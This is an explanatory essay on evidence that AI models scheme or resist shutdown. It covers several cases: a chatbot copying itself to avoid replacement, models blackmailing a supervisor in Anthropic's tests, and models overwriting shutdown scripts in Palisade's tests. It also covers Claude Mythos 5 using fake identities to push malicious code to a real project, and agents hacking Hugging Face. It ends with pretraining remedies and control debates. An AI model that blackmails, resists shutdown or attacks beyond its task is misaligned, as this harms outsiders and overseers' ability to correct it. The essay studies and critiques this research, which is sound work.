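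Researchers could test these explanations by leaving out the false name, or by giving the model a task where telling the truth would work as well as lying. If the model lied only when lying helped, the task would be the better explanation. A drive to survive does not explain the lie, because nobody had threatened GPT-4.

### The chatbot that copied itself

In July 2025 Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that its operators were going to replace with a different version on another server. He said the chatbot copied itself onto that server, and he concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traces the story to a 2024 test by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the document Anthropic published about Claude 4.

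Apollo's researchers gave the chatbot the goal of advancing renewable energy. They told it to achieve this "at all cost", added that nothing else mattered, and instructed it to repeat the goal at every step. The chatbot then came across a company email saying that the company no longer wanted to advance renewable energy and would shut the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself. Quanta Magazine concluded that the chatbot did not care about being shut down until a human told it to care.

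As the criticism says, people supplied both the goal and the means, but nobody told the chatbot to copy itself. It connected the two, a step that Hinton and Russell predict and that requires no wish to live. The test is therefore fair evidence that a model with one overriding goal can treat its survival as useful, though it is poor evidence that the model has a will of its own. Apollo also reported rare cases in which models schemed when researchers gave them a goal but did not urge them to put it above everything else.

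The test would reveal more if researchers told the chatbot that its replacement would promote renewable energy just as hard. If the chatbot still copied itself, its assigned goal could not explain why.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Researchers at Anthropic tested a variation of that kind on 16 models from several developers in "Agentic Misalignment" (Lynch et al., June 2025). In the main experiment, a model controlled an email account at a fictional company and had an assigned goal, such as promoting American industry. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Claude 4 inferred from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

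Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone at an ordinary company, because the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

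Lynch and colleagues then removed the possible motives. No model blackmailed anyone when the company's aims agreed with the model's own and nobody planned to replace it. When the company planned to replace the model with one that had the same goal, many models still turned to blackmail, and their assigned goal cannot easily explain why. In a separate scenario, a model could leak confidential documents to a rival company whose aims matched its assigned goal. Some did so even without a threat of replacement, so a drive to survive cannot explain those leaks.

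Role-play could account for both results, because both scenarios resemble familiar stories. In one, a machine finds a plot against it and a guilty secret in the same inbox. In the other, an employee betrays the firm for a cause. Anthropic's researchers attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, because the models had written out their reasons before acting. But a fictional blackmailer also reasons strategically, so the written reasons don't show whether the model was pursuing an aim or playing a character.

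Another result counts against the simplest role-play explanation, that models misbehave because they recognise the scenario as harmless fiction. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. It may still have been playing a role in the runs where it took the situation to be real. Anthropic has since reduced the behaviour and traced part of it to the text models are trained on.

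### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested 13 models in a much more mundane situation. They asked each model to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command whenever it wanted the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems, for example by overwriting the script. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

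Thorstad does not find this surprising. The models had been given a task, and as far as they could tell, a shutdown would only interrupt it. The researchers then tried adding instructions:

- A request to comply with the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.
- When they added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time.
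- When they wrote that the shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

A strong drive to survive should not disappear when somebody rewords a request. The results look more like those of a model that has two conflicting instructions and often follows the wrong one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, examined this possibility with three leading models. They took Palisade's strengthened request and added that the way to shut down was to ask for the next problem as usual. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that people were going to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, which news of imminent deletion should have strengthened. Confusion about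 the instructions explains the result better.

Unclear instructions may not explain all of the resistance, because Schlatter and colleagues also found that it varied with how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation. The wording might have triggered a weak drive to survive, or it might have prompted the models to act out a familiar scene.

Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that the problem lay largely with one model out of 13. The last point holds only when the models were explicitly asked to comply. Without that request, two OpenAI models also resisted about nine times in ten. Someone who has to stop an agent quickly may not have time to explain how it should obey, so resistance would be a fault in the product even if it came entirely from confusion.

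### The comparison with talking apes

The strongest criticism of this kind of research comes from people at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that itself tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee from the American space programme who learned 132 signs. She signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her teachers, who had raised her almost as their own child, took such combinations as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session, counted the signs and found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting Nim. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and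 over. The records fitted a simpler explanation than grammar, that Nim signed more or less at random until the food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say it relies on striking anecdotes and vague theories, uses too few control conditions, and attributes human mental states to models without good reason. In many of the experiments, researchers emphatically give a model one goal, then let it find evidence that its developers want something else. If the model keeps pursuing the first goal, researchers may call this scheming, though it might only be following the more emphatic instruction.

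They also question how much a model's written reasoning reveals. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint frequently changed the model's answer, but it appeared in the written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases. A model's written account of a scheme may therefore be as unreliable as an ape's use of sign language, and the absence of such an account is little evidence that the model isn't scheming.

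Summerfield and colleagues call for stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They think scheming is possible in theory, partly because badly specified rewards have produced unwanted behaviour before and partly because training texts are full of people plotting.

Their criticism applies most clearly to the stories of the Taskrabbit worker and the self-copying chatbot, which became much less convincing when people read the transcripts. It is less damaging to the blackmail study, which included conditions without a motive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did roughly what the critics want when they tested a more mundane explanation and found that it fitted. The comparison with apes is limited because a threatening email can ruin someone's life whatever produced it, whereas whether "water bird" was language depends on what was going on in Washoe's mind. A company deciding whether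 to give an agent access to its email can reasonably care about the agent's behaviour first.

### The attack on a real software project

A year later, UK AISI investigated behaviour that nobody had staged. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July 2026 the security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and accounted for nine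 of the 10 in which these actions occurred.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a public software project whose developers had no connection with the test. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press one of the people who maintain the project into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and kept trying. It stopped only when it had used up the text allowed for the run.

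Nobody had threatened to delete or replace Mythos 5, so a drive to survive is a poor explanation for its behaviour. UK AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task. Some instructions mistakenly put the planned route off limits, which made the task harder than the testers intended. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty instructions were not the whole cause. The testers had not told the models to leave outsiders alone because they assumed that alignment training made such a warning unnecessary.

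Confusion is a more plausible explanation. Mythos 5 referred to the developers as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which Claude models had made a similar mistake. In those tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the open internet, and they entered real systems.

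Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe, which is some reassurance that such incidents are rare. However, it looked more closely at only the 9.2 million transcripts with enough signs of internet access, and the search did not cover UK AISI's tests.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, both organisations published investigations based on replays. In a replay, researchers take the record of an earlier run up to a chosen point, edit it if they wish, and have a model continue from there. A second AI model imitates the responses of websites and other programs, so nothing reaches the real internet.

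*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's replays. In long tasks, software regularly condenses the model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers edited one such summary, written just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays Mythos 5 continued its task, and in others it answered direct questions about the situation.

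After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 replays.

If Mythos 5 had only mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character, the clarifications should have stopped it. If it had a strong aim of its own, it should have persisted despite the explicit order more often than three times in 25. The pattern fits a model that pursues its task until it meets a plain prohibition, and that fails to apply what it can state correctly when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

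Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three Claude models showed a clear gap, and the two OpenAI models showed at most a slight one. In many of the replays where a model attacked, it never mentioned possible harm in its reasoning.

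Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was in 2026, but that was the actual year. A third was that no responsible designer would send an agent to attack a stranger, which assumes that the designers wanted the attack.

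Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would presumably produce some mistakes in the other direction. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the assigned task. They hypothesise that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the work, but admit the evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The term describes something measurable here, errors that all favour carrying on, though it comes from human psychology and their colleagues who wrote about the apes might object to it.

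Anthropic's replays, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), suggest that Mythos 5 is easier to deter before an attack than to stop during one. When researchers restarted the run from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. After they edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum", which would also help explain why UK AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since they came when the malicious code was ready to submit.

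The model may still have been role-playing. Hacking contests have pretend victims, and a model that has met many such contests in training may treat whatever it finds as part of the game. A useful experiment would be to cancel the contest halfway through. A model that was attacking only to finish the task or play the game should then leave the maintainer alone. If it carried on, it would have some other reason, and the case that it has a will of its own would be much stronger.

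### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking contests to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the contest.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
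| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low attack rate does not always mean that a model respected the limits of its task. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, they usually gave a practical obstacle as the reason, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models more often wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

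In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. UK AISI is less sure, because the newer models also show much more test awareness. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's simulated contests, but much more often with the newer Claude models, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. The lower attack rates may therefore come from recognising tests rather than from better alignment.

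Suspecting that its victims are simulated can have the opposite effect on a model, which may attack because it thinks no one will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes its rate of 32% hard to interpret, although its attacks broke the rules of the contest even if the victims were simulated.

Researchers can't dismiss every such attack as a harmless reaction to a simulation, because models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 did so in July, when the maintainer was real. OpenAI has reported that a model's reasoning referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

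## How stories about evil AI change the behaviour of models trained on them

If models sometimes play the part of a scheming machine, they probably learned it from their training text. The internet contains decades of stories about computers that deceive their makers and refuse to be switched off, as well as essays by researchers who fear that real ones will do the same. Some researchers suspect that training on this writing helps cause the behaviour it describes, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment.

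### How a model learns to play an AI

In pretraining, a model gets better at predicting text by learning how different kinds of characters behave, for example that detectives ask questions and pirates look for treasure. When engineers in a story are about to shut down a computer, the computer often resists, so a model trained on many such stories will learn to predict resistance in similar scenes.

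Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but engineers can't provide an example for every situation. When the examples don't cover a case, the model may fall back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining.

Non-fiction can have this effect too, because models can learn a general statement in training and apply it in a quite different context. For example, a model trained on many articles about chatbots that flatter their users might start to flatter people once someone tells it that it is a chatbot.

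Alexander Turner of DeepMind, who has disowned his own theorem about power-seeking as a guide to alignment, warned in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training models on text about misaligned AI might make them misaligned. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a company to try the best ones on a large scale. He also told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

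### An experiment with good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test. They compared language models that differed only in the text about AI used to train them. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which is tiny by commercial standards. The four main models received different text:

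- The baseline model had ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a program removed documents that contained terms such as "Skynet", or that mentioned an AI or robot along with a word like "kills" or "deceives". This took out about 9% of the text.
- A third model had ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents in which an AI makes a harmful choice.
- A fourth had ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents in which an AI makes a good choice in a situation where a lot is at stake.

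Other AI models wrote the extra documents, in the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, film plots and passages of science fiction.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, would help an AI pursue many different goals. In one question, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers asked every question in eight formats and swapped the order of the answers, because small models often favour the first one.

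The extra documents described situations like those in the 2,671 main questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to test whether any effect carried over. They also trained versions that received the extra documents only late in pretraining. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Second set | Main questions after post-training |
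|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers also told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

Filtering web text about AI out of the training data cut misaligned choices by almost a third, so something in that text was making the baseline model choose worse. It may not have been science fiction, because the filter also removed technical writing about machine learning, pages that mentioned OpenAI, and even an article about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

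Adding bad examples throughout pretraining had a surprisingly small effect. It raised the rate on the main questions to 51%, about chance level, and made no difference on the second set. Adding a tenth as much of the same material at the end of pretraining raised the rate on the main questions to 74%, and raised it on the second set too.

Good examples had the largest effect among the models that received extra documents throughout. The rate fell to 9% on the main questions, though this could be misleading because the model had in a sense seen the answers. But it fell almost as far on the second set, from 40% to 6%.

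After the researchers gave all the models the same post-training, the model with bad examples throughout now, oddly, chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, 21% of the time against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to identify and discourage. Yet the model that got its bad examples at the end still did worse than the baseline, and the researchers have no clear explanation for why timing matters so much. The view that stories about evil AI simply make models evil doesn't explain how a model could be trained on millions of such documents and end up better behaved than the baseline.

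The experiment has other limits. The researchers only had the resources to train each model once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were also too weak to work as agents, and a model that chooses the right answer may not act on it. Mythos 5, for example, could state that an attack would harm a real person and still continue the attack.

Good examples also did not protect a model from later bad training. When the researchers trained the four main models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all four began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on risky financial advice, the model given good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when someone asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

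### Why Claude turned to blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers published an explanation of why its Claude 4 models had blackmailed a supervisor at an imaginary company. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with three hypotheses:

1. Training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Training for other abilities had produced the behaviour as a side effect.
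3. Safety training had left a gap, and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it had few examples of how to behave when using a company's email account unsupervised.

In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved fairly often under its own name and much more often when the researchers called it something else. They think the new name detached the model from the character it had learned in safety training, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. This supports the idea of a gap, but it doesn't show which stories filled it.

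The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on invented stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail. After further training on ordinary chats, this model misbehaved significantly less in honeypot tests than one that had not been trained on the stories. Training on a larger collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

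Some of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and described the characters' thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

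The benefit lasted when the researchers trained a small model further by grading its behaviour, and even a model that had not been trained on the special documents improved during this stage. They took this as evidence against their first two hypotheses. It is better evidence against the first, because the second is that training for other abilities is to blame, and this experiment included only training aimed at preventing harm.

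A different remedy needed far less text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three honeypot tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced it to about 1%.

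They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer at an electricity company asks whether to let automated defences shut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains what could go wrong and suggests faster ways to get approval. The improvement depended on the last step in preparing the conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

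Training on the test itself gave less reliable results. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. But a later study on Anthropic's research blog found that models still did worrying things in new simulations.

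### From a hypothesis to a headline

In these experiments, researchers tested the effect of adding good examples, but not whether removing stories about evil AI from Claude's pretraining would stop the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic's shorter account didn't name science fiction as the source, but the company wrote on social media that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

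Several news outlets reported this belief as a finding. Leistner (2026) reported for Euronews that the company thought it had found the reason, but the headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out "thought". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stated that Claude had done what the stories told it to do, although the article later questioned whether the explanation was complete. It also wrongly reported that the new training stories put AI characters in the same kind of difficult situation as the test. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* presented the result about changing the AI's name as a finding about blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues had reported it for the sabotage test.

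The text of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) was more careful than its headline. Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming the whole internet for its own product's behaviour.

Simon Lermen made the most detailed objection in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026). Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something helps to make it real. Lermen accepts that models learn characters in pretraining and that some of their misbehaviour is probably role-play. But he argues that Claude could have learned blackmail from stories about humans, such as an employee who doesn't want to lose a job. The test also included a secret affair and an imminent dismissal, which in a story would matter to the plot. Later training might instead have given Claude a weak drive for power. Training on positive stories could have overcome any of these causes,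 so its success would not show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail.

One reader replied that the experiments at least show that pretraining has a lasting influence, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. That seems right, and Tice and colleagues provide some independent support. A direct test would compare two models that can both work as agents and differ only in their exposure to stories about evil AI. If both blackmailed the supervisor equally often, the stories would not be the cause.

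### What follows if the behaviour is a trope

Anthropic's explanation gives sceptics a good reply to anyone who treats the blackmail as proof that capable machines want to live. A general wish to survive should not depend much on whether the machine is called Claude or Alex, and it would be surprising if training on a small collection of advice to humans removed it. If the model is copying a trope, training can change the behaviour, and Anthropic seems to have changed it, at least on the original test.

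But a trope can still cause harm. LeCun and Zador considered HAL a poor guide to how machines will behave, yet machines trained on his lines become more likely to behave like him. As The Next Web observes, a threat does its victim just as much harm if the machine is only imitating a wish to survive.

A learned trope is also different from a will. A pattern that appears in one kind of scene and fades when the model's name changes depends too much on its context to be the model's own goal. If the model pursued its survival in many different tasks, under any name and against clear instructions, it would matter much less that the goal came from a novel, since people sometimes get their ambitions from novels too.

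If the behaviour in the blackmail test came from stories, perhaps including some told by pessimists, then pessimists lose some of their most striking evidence. This does not affect their argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power, because that argument does not depend on what a machine has read. Lermen gives the example of a programming model, which can work out for itself that altering the tests it has to pass would be easier than fixing the program. He expects a superintelligence to discover the uses of power in the same way. But that is a prediction about future systems, and the blackmail test does little to confirm it.

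Associations learned from text can also make other faults worse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat at their tasks and then became more widely misaligned. When the researchers trained the models on documents that separated this kind of cheating from bad behaviour in general, the wider misalignment disappeared. The paper also reports Hubinger's worry that the problem could become far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because stories about such AIs are much darker.

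### Whether to keep warnings out of the training data

If texts about dangerous AI can make models more dangerous, the people who write warnings might seem partly responsible. Commenters on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* discussed this. One doubted that writers could make a difference by censoring themselves, since their work is a tiny part of the trillions of tokens used in training. Another thought that websites discussing misalignment should try to block the programs that collect training text.

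Lermen puts the responsibility on developers, who choose what to train on. He points out that most of the writers had no idea anyone would use their stories to build AI. It also suits an AI company for its critics to believe that their criticism causes the problem. He cautiously favours leaving stories about psychotic machines such as Skynet out of training data, but keeping essays that explain why an AI might seek power. He argues that removing the idea itself would be hopeless, because a model could learn from the Spanish conquest of the Americas that the strong sometimes overpower the weak. It might also find the missing essays once it had internet access.

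Filtering has practical drawbacks as well. The program that Tice and colleagues used was crude, and a more precise one would be harder to build. Once they had added good examples, filtering helped only a little more, reducing misaligned choices on the main questions from 9% to 4% before post-training and from 9% to 7% afterwards. Adding good examples was simpler, though it lowered the models' average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

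Tice and colleagues think good examples work better than filtering because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it. The filtered model had hardly any examples of an AI making an important decision, good or bad, so it had little to learn good behaviour from. Anthropic's results fit this explanation, since examples of refusal helped much more when they included the reasons.

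The kind of example also seems to matter. When Tice and colleagues added only fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply the lesson to more serious situations. Anthropic had more success with fiction, but it used larger models and its stories often explained the characters' decisions.

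Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering in some cases. For example, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when someone is watching, and examples of AI behaving well elsewhere in the training data wouldn't remove that knowledge.

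## The case that control will improve as AI does

When Anthropic found that Claude would blackmail a supervisor in a test, it changed the training and the blackmail stopped, at least in that test. Many sceptics expect people to keep finding and fixing the faults in each new AI system, and to get better at it with practice. If so, people could stay in charge even of systems that acquire goals nobody gave them.

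Some sceptics expect control to improve because engineers develop any technology gradually. LeCun argues that people can rewrite a machine's goals but not each other's. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope add that developers can see and adjust every number inside a model.

### Building in small steps

Pinker wrote in Popular Science that, fantasies aside, AI is like any other technology in that its makers develop it gradually, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Russell thinks AI research has yet to reach that standard.

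In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees about the past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

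Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the gradual view furthest. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things worse. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society over decades, and sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

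The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denied that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people could stay safe by controlling AI systems without also aligning them.

Much of this disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Narayanan (2026) defended his framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" something like this breaks the trend. Two months later, Amodei wrote that the process was starting across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If Amodei is right, the exception Narayanan allowed for may be close.

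The incidents of summer 2026 tested the gradual approach. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best known of them, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

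A supporter of gradual engineering can say that the failure came early, did little damage and taught the industry something, and that aviation became safe in the same way. However, the agents escaped during testing, when engineers are supposed to find faults before anyone gets hurt. The test itself gave them a chance to attack another company, a risk that engineers don't face when they test a bridge.

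### Rewriting a machine's goals

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun expected AI to be "much, much easier" to control than people and their organisations, because engineers can change a machine's objective itself, while parents and governments can influence what people want only indirectly, through education, rewards and punishments. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge could teach the machine to behave without reprogramming it.

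LeCun is right that nobody can edit a burglar's desires, while a company can retrain its model and replace every copy. But a language model has no line of code containing its goals. Developers change its behaviour through examples and grades, which is closer to education than his comparison implies. Anthropic had to try several kinds of example before finding one that worked well against blackmail.

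Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, worried that a very capable AI might defeat people's attempts to give it a safe objective. LeCun answered that people could then build an equally powerful AI to set the objective. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake pictures and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the first program has to produce better fakes.

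Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers stop improving the discriminator but let the picture-generating program keep learning, that program may end up making the same picture repeatedly because it happens to pass. An AI that sets goals for another AI could fail in a similar way, because the second AI would learn to meet the first one's standards, which would be safe only where those standards were right.

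LeCun also proposed guardian machines, built only to stop other AI systems that had gone wrong. He argued that a guardian with similar computing power would win, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule looks weaker now that general models outperform many specialised ones. A guardian could still have advantages, such as access to the other system's records and the ability to cut off its electricity. But people would have to be able to trust the guardian, and if it had been trained in a similar way to its target, it might have the same faults.

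Bengio also warned that a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system on purpose. Better steering doesn't solve this problem, because the safety of a machine whose goals are easy to change still depends on the people who can change them.

### Full access and unlimited experiments

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call an AI system a "white box" because its developers can read and change everything inside it. The human brain is a black box, so parents can only influence a child from outside. If people could calculate the exact changes to a brain that would produce kinder behaviour, raising children would be far more reliable.

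Developers can do something like this with a model, because training uses a method called gradient descent to adjust each of the model's numbers directly to improve its score. Belrose and Pope argue that this makes it hard for a model to keep a secret plot. The parts of the network that maintain the plot could be improving the score instead, so training will tend to take them apart and reuse them.

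They add that experiments on AI are easy to repeat, because researchers can put a model in a simulated situation, erase its memory and try again with one detail changed. Pope concludes that people will learn to control AI much faster than they learned to control each other, since models are cheaper to study than people, have no legal rights and can all receive the same correction. He also worries that governments and companies could use such control to gain far too much power over everyone else.

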